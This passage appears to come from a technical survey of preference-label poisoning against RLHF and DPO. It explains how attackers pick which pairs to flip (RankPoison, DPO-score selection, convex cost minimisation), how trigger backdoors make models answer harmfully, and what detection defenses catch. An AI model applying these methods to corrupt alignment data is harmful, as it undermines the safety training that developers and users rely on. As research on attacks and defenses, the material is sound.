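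This is a rough guide to how much a flip harms safety, because the gap describes the loss at fixed parameters, but the flip pushes the parameters by $\nabla_\theta d$, which can be large even when $d$ is zero. The absolute value also excludes pairs with a gap of $-4$, where the annotator probably made a mistake and a flip would correct it.

### Longer answers, at some cost in safety

In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with RLHF on a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs, so a 5 percent budget allowed roughly 16,500 flips. Their random baseline flipped the same number of pairs, drawn from those that passed step 1, so the comparison measures only what steps 2 and 3 add.

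| Training labels | Average answer length, tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the filter | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

The share of harmful answers rose by a third, although the paper's abstract states that the attack does not hurt safety performance. Random flips did more harm to safety and lengthened the answers less. Filtering to limit the harm also kept the increase in length to less than half of what was possible.

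RankPoison also outperformed random flips on a larger model and another dataset. With LLaMA-13B, it raised the share of harmful answers from 4.7 to 5.4 percent, while random flips raised it to 12.1 percent. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, random flips left the average answer length at about 42 tokens, while RankPoison increased it to 55 without increasing harmful answers.

Neither method made the answers longer at a budget of 1 percent, and RankPoison needed at least 3 percent to do so. Rank-by-distance promoted a single response with a budget of 0.3 percent, but a general habit such as answer length is harder to change because unpoisoned pairs throughout the dataset also affect it. The effect weakened at budgets above 5 percent. If the filter leaves 25 percent of the data and the budget is 20 percent, step 3 can reject only one in five of the remaining pairs.

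The second round of training also makes the outcome hard to predict. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) favoured longer responses more strongly than reward models trained for two or three epochs, yet the language model trained with it by reinforcement learning gave the shortest answers.

As a defense, the researchers removed the 5 percent of training pairs with the highest loss. The share of longer answers fell from 73 to 65 percent, but harmful answers rose to 12 percent. The quality filter probably helps the flipped pairs avoid removal. Under the clean model, flipping a pair with a gap of 0.2 raises its loss only from 0.60 to 0.80, whereas an honest annotator's mistake on a pair with a gap of 4 has a loss of 4.02.

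### Three rules for DPO

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) wanted to make models give harmful answers on any topic. They used 42,537 harmlessness comparisons and three language models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B). The attacker first trains a model with DPO on the clean data, then uses it to select pairs by one of three rules.

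- The DPO score is the margin by which the trained model favours the chosen response, measured relative to the reference model. The attacker flips the pairs with the largest margins.
- Gradient projection computes each pair's training gradient and flips the pairs whose gradients extend furthest along the average gradient.
- The semantic diversity rule takes a larger set of pairs with high DPO scores, groups them by the meaning of their prompts, and draws equally from each group. This is meant to prevent one type of harm from dominating.

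In the notation of the DPO loss, the score of a pair is

$$d_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

The attacker can compute the margin $d_i$ from the probabilities the two models assign to the responses, without any gradient. Pathmanathan and colleagues justify using it by the DPO gradient, which weights each pair by $\sigma(-d_i)$. But a large margin means a small weight, and flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by the same vector however confident the model is, so the margin doesn't measure the size of that shift.

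It does contain information about the direction. Suppose the policy is log-linear, so that the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses is linear in the parameters, and let $v_i$ be the difference between the responses' features. Then

$$d_i = \beta\,(\theta_{\text{clean}} - \theta_{\text{ref}})^\top v_i,$$

and flipping the pair adds $\beta v_i$ to its gradient. The flips with the highest scores therefore push the parameters most directly back towards the reference model, undoing the safety training. This is the same ranking that gradient alignment gives for an attacker whose target is the reference model. For a neural network the equation holds only approximately, if training has not moved the parameters far.

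Gradient projection did better than random selection but worse than the DPO score. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that the score works better because it maximizes the error of the clean training process. Another likely reason is that each gradient still contains the weight $\sigma(-d_i)$, so gradient projection tends to select pairs the model has not yet learned rather than those with the largest margins. Using gradient projection to narrow a set already chosen by score weakened the attack. With Mistral and 1 percent of the data, it reduced the effect after five epochs from 4.57 to 2.82 on the scale used in the next table. The diversity rule did not consistently improve the results either.

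These results are not evidence against influence estimates, which take into account the curvature and a specific goal. When Min and colleagues reversed the labels their influence estimates identified as harmful, a reward model's accuracy improved by up to 14 percent on tests for length bias and up to 16 percent on tests for flattery.

### Scored and random flips compared

The main attack plants a backdoor, as FLIP does in image classifiers. The attacker adds a fixed piece of text, the trigger, to the prompt of each selected pair and then flips the pair's label.

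Pathmanathan and colleagues measured success with a clean reward model, comparing its ratings of answers with and without the trigger on 200 test prompts. The table shows the average difference in rating after five epochs; higher values mean more harmful answers. The Mistral and Gemma figures come from the longer preprint, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024).

| Pairs poisoned | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, scored | Mistral, random | Mistral, scored | Gemma, random | Gemma, scored |
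|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.08 | | |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Choosing pairs by score mattered most when 0.5 or 1 percent of the pairs were poisoned, rates at which random poisoning had little effect. At 0.1 percent, or about 43 pairs, neither method worked.

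The paper's main result is that attacking 0.5 percent of the data, about 212 pairs selected by score, has as much effect as attacking 4 to 5 percent chosen at random. This holds for Llama 2 when GPT-4 rates the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five epochs, the average rating was 3.42 with 0.5 percent selected by score and 3.43 with 4 percent chosen at random. By the reward model's ratings, the scored attack needed about 1 percent of the data to match 4 percent chosen at random, which is still a reduction of about three quarters.

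The attack also became stronger with more epochs and with a lower $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

Rando and Tramèr had earlier attacked RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, choosing the pairs with the largest reward gaps did not make that attack more efficient. They suspect that RLHF's two training stages protect it against selective attacks. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO and PPO were about equally vulnerable.

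The scores depend on the model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent of pairs, far more than the 0.5 percent expected by chance, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who cannot access the victim's model might therefore use a similar model, but Pathmanathan and colleagues measured only this overlap and did not run such an attack.

### Flips without a trigger

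An annotator who can only submit judgments cannot add a trigger to prompts. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25 percent of the pairs, selected by DPO score, to do as much damage as flipping 50 percent at random, which removes all preference information from the labels. The scored attack took more than 10,000 flips, which they consider impractical. Even randomly selected pairs with a trigger were more effective than scored flips without one.

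This is probably because few or no honest pairs contain the trigger, so the poisoned pairs don't have to outweigh contrary evidence. In an attack without a trigger, honest comparisons of similar responses still train the model toward the correct preference.

An attacker can avoid editing prompts by using, as the trigger, an ordinary word that already appears in many questions. In a version of RankPoison, Wang and colleagues flipped only pairs whose prompts contained such a word. The poisoned chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one to 70 percent of questions with the word and 54 percent of those without it. The attack also affected the safety of answers to questions without the word, where the share of harmful answers rose from 8.5 to 14.3 percent.

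### Looking for the poisoned pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested detection methods on models trained on data in which 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned with a trigger. A spectral method, which looks for outliers in the model's internal representations, failed to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. Clustering the gradients did not help either, because the clusters made up mostly of poisoned pairs contained only one to five examples each.

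Removing the 10 percent of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the 10 percent with the lowest loss worked better against the DPO-score attack and caught about 60 percent of its poisoned pairs, presumably because the model had by then learned the trigger so well that the flipped labels produced low loss. However, the poisoned pairs that remain amount to about 2 percent of the original dataset, and 1 percent was enough for a strong effect on Mistral. Removing low-loss pairs also failed when the poisoned pairs were selected at random or by gradient projection.

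A defender can also score preference pairs in advance. The DPO defense by Yang and colleagues removes the pairs whose flips could have the largest effect, whether or not anyone has flipped them. It helps most when the attacker concentrates on such pairs.

### Do larger models resist better?

Fu and colleagues ran two trigger-based attacks on 22 language models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In the first, the attacker rewrites 3 percent of the preferred responses to mention a particular company, politician or political topic. In the second, the attacker flips 5 percent of the pairs to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. To make the flips harder to notice, the attacker favors pairs whose responses are similar in overall quality, a rule much like RankPoison's quality filter.

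The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family. For the inserted names, it shows the increase in how often the model mentions the name, in percentage points. For the flips, it shows the drop in a reward model's rating of the targeted quality. Both are averages over four targets.

| Family | Sizes, billions of parameters | Inserted names | Flipped preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 and 32 | 8.0 and 54.0 | 16.3 and 33.5 |
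| Qwen-1.5 | 4 and 14 | 36.8 and 81.9 | 24.5 and 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 | 9.7 and 15.0 | 13.1 and 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 | 10.6 and 8.9 | 20.1 and 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 and 9 | 2.3 and 0.7 | 24.1 and 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7 and 13 | 66.9 and 12.0 | 20.2 and 24.0 |

Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed. That is true for inserted names, but flipped preferences did more damage to the larger model in all six families. In Qwen-2.5, the damage increased at every step through six sizes. A larger model may lose more quality if its answers were better to begin with, but the results don't support the idea that size protects against flips.

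The results for inserted names depend heavily on the trigger. With one company name, the success rate on Llama-3-8B was 6 percent with the standard trigger and 97 percent with another, so some of the differences between models may come from the choice of trigger.

Replacing DPO with another training method changed little. On Llama-2-7B, the average damage from flips was 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a variant designed for noisy preferences. The most resistant of the five methods, IPO, reduced it to 22.7.

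### How the effect grows with the poisoned share

Fu and colleagues varied the share of rewritten responses from 0.01 to 5 percent and found that the logarithm of a name's frequency $f$ rises roughly linearly with the poisoned share $r$. For one name on Llama-3-8B, the fit is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

The frequency therefore doubles with every additional 0.48 percentage points of poisoned data. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour. This seems overstated, since under the formula 0.1 percent of poisoned data raises the frequency by only about 15 percent from a tiny starting value.

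Exponential growth also cannot continue for long. Another fit for the same model predicts a frequency of 189 percent at a poisoned share of 3 percent, where the measured increase was 86 points. The DPO-score attack on Mistral shows a more plausible pattern, in which the effect is zero at 0.1 percent, rises steeply up to 1 percent and then levels off. Fu and colleagues fitted their formula only to rewritten responses, so it may not apply to flips.

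### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained by DPO with 10 percent poisoned pairs learned to give the attacker's preferred response a higher probability than the alternative. The attack also succeeded more often on new prompts than without poisoning, but the preference carried over only partially to the responses the models wrote themselves. A score based on preference margins could therefore overestimate how much a model's own answers will change.

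Random flips still do limited damage to recent models. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for Qwen-3-1.7B and measured how often the resulting policy beat the model from before preference training. On one dataset, the policy's win rate fell from 63.4 to 55.5 percent with 20 percent of the labels flipped, and to 43.9 percent with 40 percent flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studies a case between random and deliberate flips, where the chance of a flip depends on features of the pair, such as length. *TPO* (2026) tests a training method's robustness against both random flips and flips selected by margin.

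Attackers can also select pairs in other ways. *SAFER* uses interpretable features inside a reward model to choose which safety comparisons to poison or clean. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* tests a malicious training platform that uses a classifier to find comparisons linked to hate speech. Flipping all of these comparisons lowered the overall accuracy of two small reward models, from 65.7 to 59.1 percent in one and from 66.7 to 63.4 percent in the other.

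An attacker who can edit the data may have a stronger option than flipping labels. On one task with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B, *DPOison-VL* (2026) slightly altered the images, left every preference label correct, and achieved a higher success rate than flipping.

### How close the scores come to the best selection

There are about $10^{578}$ ways to choose 212 pairs from 42,537, and nobody knows how much damage the most damaging choice would do. Doing more damage than random flips is a weak test of a selection method. A score computed only once cannot account for two flips that duplicate each other's effect, or for changes in the model as it trains on the flipped data.

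RankPoison's own results show that it does not find the best set of preference pairs. With the same budget, Wang and colleagues got a better selection on both measures by replacing the clean reward model in the quality filter with a separate model that detects harmful content. The share of longer answers rose from 73.1 to 75.7 percent, and the share of harmful answers fell from 9.9 to 8.3 percent.

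Kusaka and colleagues start from an existing attack and look for a smaller set of flips that produces the same reward function. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives conditions under which its algorithms provably recover the right flips for log-linear DPO. No comparable guarantee exists for RankPoison or the DPO score.

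## The cheapest flips by convex optimization

An attacker who uses RankPoison or the DPO score picks flips by a rule and accepts whatever model results. In a November 2025 paper by Kusaka and colleagues, the attacker instead starts with a target reward function, either designed by hand or taken from an earlier attack, and looks for the fewest flips that would make training produce it. If the reward model is linear in fixed features, this is a convex problem, and a standard solver can find the minimum without estimating the effect of any single flip.

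The attacker is an annotator with access to the whole labelled dataset. They can change preference labels but not prompts or responses.

### A share of annotators in place of a label

Suppose $m$ annotators judge each of $N$ pairs, and let $q_i$ be the share who prefer response $y_i$ to response $z_i$. With ten annotators, $q_i$ is a multiple of 0.1, and flipping one judgment changes it by 0.1. Kusaka and colleagues relax $q_i$ to any value between 0 and 1. A share of 0.5 can occur in real data, when the annotators split evenly, unlike half a class label. The relaxation is less natural when each pair has only one annotator, because the share is then always 0 or 1.

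The reward model is $R(x,y) = w^\top\phi(x,y)$. The features $\phi$, called the embedding, are the values that a language model computes just before its output layer, and for now training adjusts only $w$. With $v_i = \phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,z_i)$ for the feature difference of pair $i$, the average annotator's loss on all pairs is

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^N \big[q_i\log\sigma(w^\top v_i) + (1-q_i)\log\sigma(-w^\top v_i)\big].$$

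At the end of training its gradient is zero, so

$$\sum_i \big(q_i - \sigma(w^\top v_i)\big)v_i = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i q_i v_i = \sum_i \sigma(w^\top v_i)\,v_i.$$

The labels appear only on the left and the parameters only on the right, so two sets of shares with the same feature-weighted sum $\sum_i q_i v_i$ give the same condition on $w$. Because the loss is convex, every $w$ that meets this condition minimizes it. There is at most one such $w$ if the feature differences span all $n$ dimensions of the embedding.

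The two datasets even have the same loss at every $w$, because the labels enter the Bradley-Terry loss only through the term $-w^\top\sum_i q_i v_i$, which is the same for both. Full-batch gradient descent therefore takes the same steps on either dataset.

On a leaderboard, where each competitor has its own feature, the feature-weighted sum amounts to a count of each competitor's wins. For a fixed set of matches, rearranging the results without changing anyone's number of wins leaves all the Bradley-Terry scores unchanged.

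### The convex program

Let $\Phi$ be the $n \times N$ matrix with the columns $v_i$, so that the feature-weighted sum is $\Phi q$. Write $q^O$ for the original shares, $q^A$ for the shares after an existing attack, and $\zeta = q - q^O$ for the change that the attacker wants to find. The cheapest attack solves

$$\min_\zeta\; \|\zeta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(q^A - q^O), \qquad -q^O \le \zeta \le 1 - q^O.$$

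The equality ensures that the new labels train the same reward model as the existing attack, and the inequalities keep every share between 0 and 1. If the attacker has a target reward vector $w_A$ instead of an existing attack, they set $q^A_i = \sigma(w_A^\top v_i)$. These values lie between 0 and 1, so with fractional shares an attacker can reach any reward function the model can represent.

To count flips, the attacker minimizes $\sum_i|\zeta_i|$, which is the number of flips divided by $m$. Splitting each change into an increase $\zeta_i^+$ and a decrease $\zeta_i^-$ removes the absolute values and gives a linear program:

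$$\min\; \sum_i (\zeta_i^+ + \zeta_i^-) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi(\zeta^+ - \zeta^-) = \Phi(q^A - q^O), \quad 0 \le \zeta^+ \le 1 - q^O, \quad 0 \le \zeta^- \le q^O.$$

With $n$ equations and $N$ pairs, the labels can change in at least $N - n$ independent directions without affecting the trained model. A dataset of 160,800 pairs and an embedding with 3,072 features leave at least 157,728 such directions. The attacker moves along them to reduce the objective of the convex program. Fractional shares make this tractable, since choosing whole flips instead is NP-hard in general, as Yang and colleagues note for log-linear DPO.

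### Two flips in place of four

Suppose ten annotators each compare three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. The feature difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences:

$$\phi(A) - \phi(C) = \big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big) + \big(\phi(B) - \phi(C)\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_3 = v_1 + v_2.$$

Raising the first two shares by 0.2 each adds $0.2v_1 + 0.2v_2$ to the feature-weighted sum and changes the shares by 0.4 in total. Raising only the third share by 0.2 adds $0.2v_3$, the same vector, with a total change of 0.2. The counts below assume the annotators were evenly split at first.

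| | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C | Prefer A to C | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | |
| Original attack | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 |
| Cheaper attack | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 |

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, both attacks produce a model that gives A a 57 percent chance of beating B, B a 57 percent chance of beating C, and A a 63 percent chance of beating C. The model matches neither set of shares because it has only two score gaps to fit three comparisons.

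Adding features does not remove this redundancy, since the equation for $v_3$ holds for any fixed embedding. But one malicious annotator can move a share by only 0.1, so even the smaller attack needs two annotators. An attacker who controls a single annotator could add the limit $|\zeta_i| \le 0.1$ to the program, which would remain linear.

### Bounds on the cost

Kusaka and colleagues also bound the minimum cost from below and above without solving the program. Let $a = q^A - q^O$ be the change made by the original attack, and let

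$$c = \Phi^\dagger\Phi\,a$$

be its projection onto the row space of $\Phi$, where $\Phi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse. The projection keeps the part of the change that affects training and discards the rest.

The lower bound is

$$\|\zeta\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|c\|_2^2}{\|c\|_*},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. When the cost is a count of flips, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of $c$. The bound then follows in two steps. Every permitted change $\zeta$ has the same projection $c$, so $c^\top\zeta = \|c\|_2^2$. That inner product is also at most $\max_i|c_i|$ times $\sum_i|\zeta_i|$. An attack is therefore necessarily expensive if its effective part is spread thinly over many pairs.

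For the upper bound, the attacker tries $c$ itself as the change. If every share in $q^O + c$ lies between 0 and 1, the minimum cost is at most $\|c\|$. Otherwise, they mix $c$ with the original attack until every share is back in range, which gives

$$\min\left\{\left\|\frac{e\,a + s\,c}{e+s}\right\|,\; \|a\|\right\}.$$

The excess $e$ is the furthest any share in $q^O + c$ falls outside the range, and the slack $s$ is the smallest distance from any target share to 0 or 1.

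In the three-pair example, $a = (0.2, 0.2, 0)$ and $c = (0.067, 0.067, 0.133)$. The upper bound is 0.267, and the lower bound is $0.0267/0.133 = 0.2$. The attack that changes only the third share reaches the lower bound, so no attack with a smaller total change produces the same model.

The upper bound is often useless for real preference data. With one label per pair, every target share is 0 or 1, so the slack is zero. If the projection then leaves the permitted range at all, the bound reverts to the value given by the original attack.

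The lower bound is more useful to a defender, because an attacker with $K$ flips cannot exactly reach a target whose lower bound is above $K$. It does not rule out attacks that only need to get close to the target.

Kusaka and colleagues prove that extra features never reduce the label flips needed to reach the same target, provided the richer embedding can express everything the poorer one can. They conclude that more features make a model more robust to label flips. The proof compares the flips needed for one fixed target under fixed embeddings, so it does not conflict with the greater damage that Fu and colleagues measured in larger language models.

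### Turning shares back into whole labels

The full attack, Poisoning Cost Minimization (PCM), solves the program, then rounds each share to the nearest multiple of $1/m$ and assigns the labels accordingly. Before rounding, the new labels train exactly the same linear reward model as the original attack, but rounding generally changes the model.

When the original labels are whole numbers, a general property of linear programs guarantees an optimal solution in which at most $n$ shares, one for each equation, are fractional. In that solution, the attacker leaves every other pair alone or flips it completely, so rounding is a minor problem when the attack changes far more than $n$ pairs.

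Kusaka and colleagues tested PCM on random feature vectors with 1,000 or 3,000 features and between roughly 10,000 and 100,000 pairs. They simulated one to ten annotators per pair and generated five datasets for each setting. They post-processed two attacks. The first flipped each label with a probability of 10 percent. The second, a version of RankPoison with a 10 percent budget, promoted responses with a high value of the first feature instead of long responses.

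PCM began to save flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The savings then grew linearly with dataset size for random flips and more slowly for RankPoison. The slower growth is probably because RankPoison's flips all push the model in a similar direction, so less of their effect cancels out and PCM has fewer unnecessary flips to remove.

The number of annotators hardly affected the cost, but it did affect accuracy. With one annotator per pair and a large dataset, the reward model's predicted preferences under PCM differed from those under the original attack by about a tenth of the difference between the original attack and clean training. More annotators reduced this error, which would be zero without rounding.

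The projected cost $\|c\|$ was also a good upper bound whenever it was below the original cost, although the theory does not guarantee this. It was three to four times the lower bound.

### Saving flips in language model training

For a more realistic test, Kusaka and colleagues used RankPoison to flip 5 percent of the labels in three preference datasets, aiming to make answers longer, and then applied PCM to these flips. They trained three language models from 2023 and 2024 on the resulting data, using DPO for three epochs. This training changes the whole network, but the attacker solved the linear program with the embedding from before training, as if it were fixed.

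On the smallest dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, PCM did not reduce the number of label flips. The dataset has 3,820 pairs, and after the team set aside a fifth for testing, 3,056 remained, fewer than the 3,072 features of the smallest model. The table shows the other two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 pairs and HH-RLHF with 160,800. Its last two columns give the average increase in answer length compared with a model trained on clean labels.

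| Dataset and model | Features | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Longer answers, RankPoison | Longer answers, with PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
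| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The reduction in flips grows with the number of pairs per feature in all six cases, as the theory suggests. In the best case, PCM reduced the flips from 8,040 to about 5,600. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the original attack made about 3,700 flips, roughly as many as there are features, so rounding could affect most of the changes.

The evidence that PCM preserves the attack's effect is weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, PCM removed 30 percent of the flips but also half of the increase in length. For the two Llama models on the same dataset, the decreases in length are smaller than the standard errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B gave longer answers after PCM had removed flips, although the attack should have had the same effect with and without PCM.

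The experiments also do not compare PCM with RankPoison at a smaller budget. An attacker could make 30 percent fewer flips just by lowering RankPoison's budget, and the results for Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF do not show that PCM does any better than that. Kusaka and colleagues measured only answer length, so it is also unclear whether PCM limits harmful answers as well as RankPoison does.

### When training also changes the features

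If training adjusts the embedding as well as $w$, the victim can get different reward functions from the same labels, depending on the starting point and the training algorithm. Kusaka and colleagues therefore weaken the attacker's goal, so that the target only has to be one of the functions that minimize the loss.

In the worst case for the victim, the embedding is flexible enough to collapse into a single feature, the target reward itself. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the target rewards of the two responses in pair $i$. The $n$ equations then shrink to one:

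$$\sum_i d_i\,\zeta_i = \sum_i d_i\,(q^A_i - q^O_i).$$

This equation means only that scaling the target reward up or down would not reduce the loss. The attacker can solve the remaining problem by sorting the labels by gap size $|d_i|$ and changing those with the largest gaps first, each in the direction that brings the two sides of the equation closer, until the sides are equal.

The number of flips required can be very small, and no attack on the trained embedding can reach the target with fewer. But Kusaka and colleagues consider this number too pessimistic as a prediction. Many other reward functions fit the flipped labels equally well, and nothing leads training to the one the attacker wants. A suitable embedding also may not exist.

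### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

An attacker who can write new comparisons can use feature differences that are not already in the dataset. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) calculates how many new pairs are enough to impose a target policy. The analysis is purely theoretical and assumes that the attacker can find two responses with any desired feature difference. The victim's loss includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large parameters.

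Consider RLHF without any honest data, and let $w^\dagger$ be a reward vector that produces the target policy. The attacker adds $k$ identical pairs whose feature difference points along $w^\dagger$ and whose reward gap under $w^\dagger$ is $t$. Each pair pushes the parameters towards $w^\dagger$ and the penalty pulls them back to zero. The two balance at $w^\dagger$ if

$$k\,\frac{t}{1+e^t} = \lambda\|w^\dagger\|^2.$$

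A pair has little effect if its gap is small, because the responses are too similar, or if its gap is large, because the model already predicts the preference confidently. The fraction reaches its maximum of about 0.278 at $t = 1.28$, so the attacker needs about $\lambda\|w^\dagger\|^2/0.278$ pairs, which is 90 when $\lambda = 1$ and $\|w^\dagger\| = 5$. The derivation builds on *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015), which gives the smallest training sets that teach a chosen model to logistic regression and other linear learners.

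Honest data make the attack much harder. For single responses to prompts, Nika and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\lambda\|w^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\,\|w^\dagger\|}{0.278}$$

added pairs, rounded up, are enough when the dataset already contains $\bar n$ honest ones. With 10,000 honest pairs, the 90 in the example become about 359,000. Yang and colleagues describe this result as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the original dataset. However, the formula is an upper bound, so a better attack might need far fewer.

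Flipping labels has two advantages over adding pairs. The total change in shares cannot exceed $N$, the number of pairs in the dataset, whereas the bound for added pairs is 36 times the size of the dataset in this example. Each flip is also stronger, because it removes an honest judgment as well as adding a false one. A flip changes the gradient by the full feature difference, while an added pair with the best gap of 1.28 contributes only 22 percent of its own feature difference. Yang and colleagues consider flips practically plausible partly because the attacker doesn't have to insert many new pairs. However, an attacker who adds pairs can choose the direction of each pair's contribution to the gradient.

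For DPO without honest data, the number of pairs depends on how far the target policy's parameters $\theta^\dagger$ are from those of the reference model. Nika and colleagues assume a log-linear policy and a penalty on this distance, which the standard DPO loss does not include. Apart from rounding and a small tolerance, the attacker needs

$$\frac{\lambda\,\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{0.278}$$

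pairs, so a target twice as far away takes four times as many. This figure is both an upper and a lower bound, though the two use different tolerances.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. Their proof divides a lower bound for DPO by an upper bound for RLHF. With honest data, the DPO bound is the formula above minus $\bar n$, so it is positive only for distant targets, and the comparison gives no information for closer ones. For 10,000 honest pairs and $\lambda = 1$, the distance must exceed about 53. Since the features have length at most 1, a change of that size can shift the log-odds between two responses by up to 106.

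## Flips against Direct Preference Optimization as a sum of fixed vectors

Many preference datasets store a single label per pair, so an attacker cannot submit the fractional shares that Kusaka and colleagues' convex program produces. In the first of two 2026 papers on DPO, Yang and colleagues allow only whole flips. They study log-linear policies, for which each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector. The attacker can therefore calculate exactly how any set of flips changes the gradient, but finding a small set whose vectors add up to the right total is hard.

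The attacker knows the dataset, the features and the training objective, but can change only the labels. They want training to produce a particular target policy with as few flips as possible.

### Why the shift is constant

A log-linear policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{\psi(x,y)^\top\theta}$, where $\psi$ is a fixed feature vector of length at most 1. For pair $i$, let

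$$v_i = \beta\big(\psi(x_i,y_w) - \psi(x_i,y_l)\big).$$

This is the feature difference from the previous section, now multiplied by $\beta$. The normalizing factors cancel, so the margin behind the DPO score is

$$z_i(\theta) = v_i^\top(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(z_i)$ with the original label and $-\log\sigma(-z_i)$ after a flip. The gradients of these two losses are $-\sigma(-z_i)\,v_i$ and $\sigma(z_i)\,v_i$. Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, a flip changes the gradient by

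$$\sigma(z_i)\,v_i + \sigma(-z_i)\,v_i = v_i.$$

The parameters affect a pair's gradient both before and after a flip, but not the difference between the two. If the model gives the preferred response a 95 percent chance of winning, a flip changes the pair's gradient from $-0.05\,v_i$ to $0.95\,v_i$. At 50 percent, the gradient goes from $-0.5\,v_i$ to $0.5\,v_i$. A defender can calculate the vectors before training, and Trim-K training uses their lengths to decide which pairs to remove.

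### From a target policy to a target sum

The victim minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma(z_i(\theta)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2.$$

The penalty, which Nika and colleagues also use, makes the loss strongly convex, so training ends at the only point where the gradient is zero.

Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the parameters of the target policy and $g^\dagger$ the gradient of the clean loss at $\theta^\dagger$. If the attacker flips a set of pairs, the gradient at $\theta^\dagger$ becomes $g^\dagger$ plus the sum of their vectors, and training ends at the target if this total is zero. With $t = -g^\dagger$, and with the vectors $v_i$ as the columns of a matrix $V$, the attacker's problem is

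$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\; \sum_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad Vx = t.$$

No inverse Hessian appears because the attacker evaluates the gradient where training should end, not where clean training ended. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, if the attacker wants a tie, the target gap is zero. At that gap, each of A's 70 wins contributes $-0.5$ to the gradient and each of its 30 losses contributes $0.5$, for a total of $-20$. Flipping a win adds 1, so the attacker needs exactly 20 flips. The linear estimate, made at the gap from clean training, was 18.

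### How a small residual limits the distance to the target

An attacker will rarely find whole flips that hit $t$ exactly, so they accept a residual $\|Vx - t\| \le \varepsilon$. This residual is the length of the gradient that remains at $\theta^\dagger$. If the curvature of the loss is at least $m$ in every direction, the gradient's length is at least $m$ times the distance from the minimum. The trained parameters $\hat\theta$ therefore satisfy

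$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\dagger\| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

Yang and colleagues bound the distance between the two policies using a lemma from Nika and colleagues. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the policies' response probabilities, averaged over prompts, so it lies between 0 and 2. With $d$ features, it is at most $2\sqrt d\,\varepsilon/m$.

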